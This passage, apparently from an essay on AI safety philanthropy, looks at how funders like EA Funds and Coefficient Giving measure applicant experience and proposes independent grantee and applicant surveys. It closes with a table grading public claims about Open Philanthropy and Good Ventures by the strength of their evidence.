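EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and two sister funds, gave older feedback scores in a 2024 discussion. In *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, an applicant to one of the sister funds had complained of waiting almost five months without a final decision and turning down other work in the meantime. Several other people there reported waits of three or four months or unanswered emails. A manager replied with average scores from EA Funds' anonymous feedback form: 4.67 out of 5 for the application process, 4.58 for processing time, 4.3 for evaluation time and 4.7 for communication.

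The scores are much higher than the complaints would suggest. The manager's explanation was that a few very slow applications made the experience much worse. That is plausible, but the manager didn't say how many people had filled in the form or how many of them had been refused.

The manager's figures for speed had a similar weakness. The median decision took 15 days among applications from the previous 30 days, and 20 days among those from the previous 90. One applicant objected that the 30-day window leaves out everyone who has waited more than a month. The applicant asked for the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentile decision times for older applications, and the share still waiting for an answer. Coefficient Giving could publish these figures for its AI calls without surveying anyone.

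### The independent alternative

Many foundations pay an outside organisation to survey their grantees. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, runs anonymous surveys and gives each foundation a Grantee Perception Report, which compares its scores with those of other funders. It has done this for over 300 foundations, according to ClimateWorks' *Listening to lead* (2025). The Hewlett Foundation has commissioned the reports for more than two decades, according to its *Grantee Feedback*.

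The comparison between funders is the main advantage over a funder's own survey. Grantees probably flatter all their funders a little, so a score of 4.6 is less impressive than it looks, but the ranking is still informative if they flatter every funder equally. Grantees in AI safety may flatter more, because one funder can provide 80% of an organisation's budget, so Coefficient Giving might rank higher than it should.

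The surveys can still produce unfavorable results. The Ford Foundation's *Closing the Feedback Loop* describes four reports between 2008 and 2017 that consistently found Ford had much to improve. ClimateWorks learned that nearly a quarter of its grantees wanted a clearer account of its strategy, and that grantees spent an average of 50 hours on each grant, including applications and reports, compared with 48 for funders in general. Coefficient Giving's own estimate of about 20 hours covers only the investigation, and its grantees might give a different number.

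Surveying a large enough sample of grantees wouldn't be hard. The Packard Foundation got replies from 629 grantees in 2018, a response rate of 58%, and published the report. At that rate, a survey of the recipients of Coefficient Giving's 226 AI safety grants in 2025 would get about 130 replies, or somewhat fewer if some recipients held several grants.

A survey of grantees alone would miss rejected applicants, but some foundations survey both grantees and applicants. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) presents findings from both groups, and the Longwood Foundation's *Feedback* page mentions a similar pair of surveys. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation surveys all its applicants and grantees every other year, and also asks people for short anonymous ratings at key points in the process. A survey like that would reach professors and people rejected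 at the first form, who are unlikely to write a forum post but might answer an email. GiveWell's 23% suggests that many rejected applicants wouldn't reply, so Coefficient Giving would need to invite a lot of them and publish their answers separately from grantees'.

### What the main claims rest on

Until there is such a survey, readers have to judge each claim by its source, because some claims in the public accounts are much better supported than others.

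| Claim | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Center for AI Policy's refusal contained no scores | Document | The published email |
| Epoch AI's grants were uneven from year to year | Document | Its own list of grants |
| Most applicants refused at the first form get no reasons | Documents and witnesses | The funder's calls and a few applicants |
| Good Ventures ruled out some work for reasons other than its expected results | Several witnesses | Moskovitz, Berger, Muehlhauser and Habryka |
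| Open Philanthropy sometimes subtracted other funders' grants from its own | Two witnesses | Nanda and an anonymous grantee |
| Open Philanthropy was slow to engage with Apart | One witness | Apart |
| One unwelcome project could cost a group all its funding | Second-hand | Habryka, citing several staff |
| Open Philanthropy pressed FAR.AI to change its work | Second-hand | Habryka, citing nobody by name |
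| Staff couldn't argue for exceptions because they had too little contact with Good Ventures | One person's inference | Habryka |
| Public criticism of Good Ventures costs grantees money | One person's inference | Habryka |

Four of the ten claims depend on Habryka, which is easy to miss because other people repeat them. Chen reposted one of his comments, the podcast hosts summarised his theory, and their readers then argued about the summary. These all count as one source. The retelling also introduces errors. One reader of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* took him to mean that Open Philanthropy couldn't evaluate grants, and another that it would make good grants if Good Ventures let it. Habryka rejected both readings, the second because he thought Open Philanthropy had made serious mistakes of its own.

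The claim about Good Ventures' exclusions is the best supported of the disputed claims, because Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's staff confirmed it even though they had reason to play it down. Several people also support the funder's explanation that a shortage of grantmakers causes delays, but all of them work or worked for the funder, and the explanation helps to excuse the funder.

Green-Lowe's email shows the reasons Open Philanthropy gave him, but only the investigator's internal write-up could show whether those reasons decided the case, and Open Philanthropy hasn't published it.
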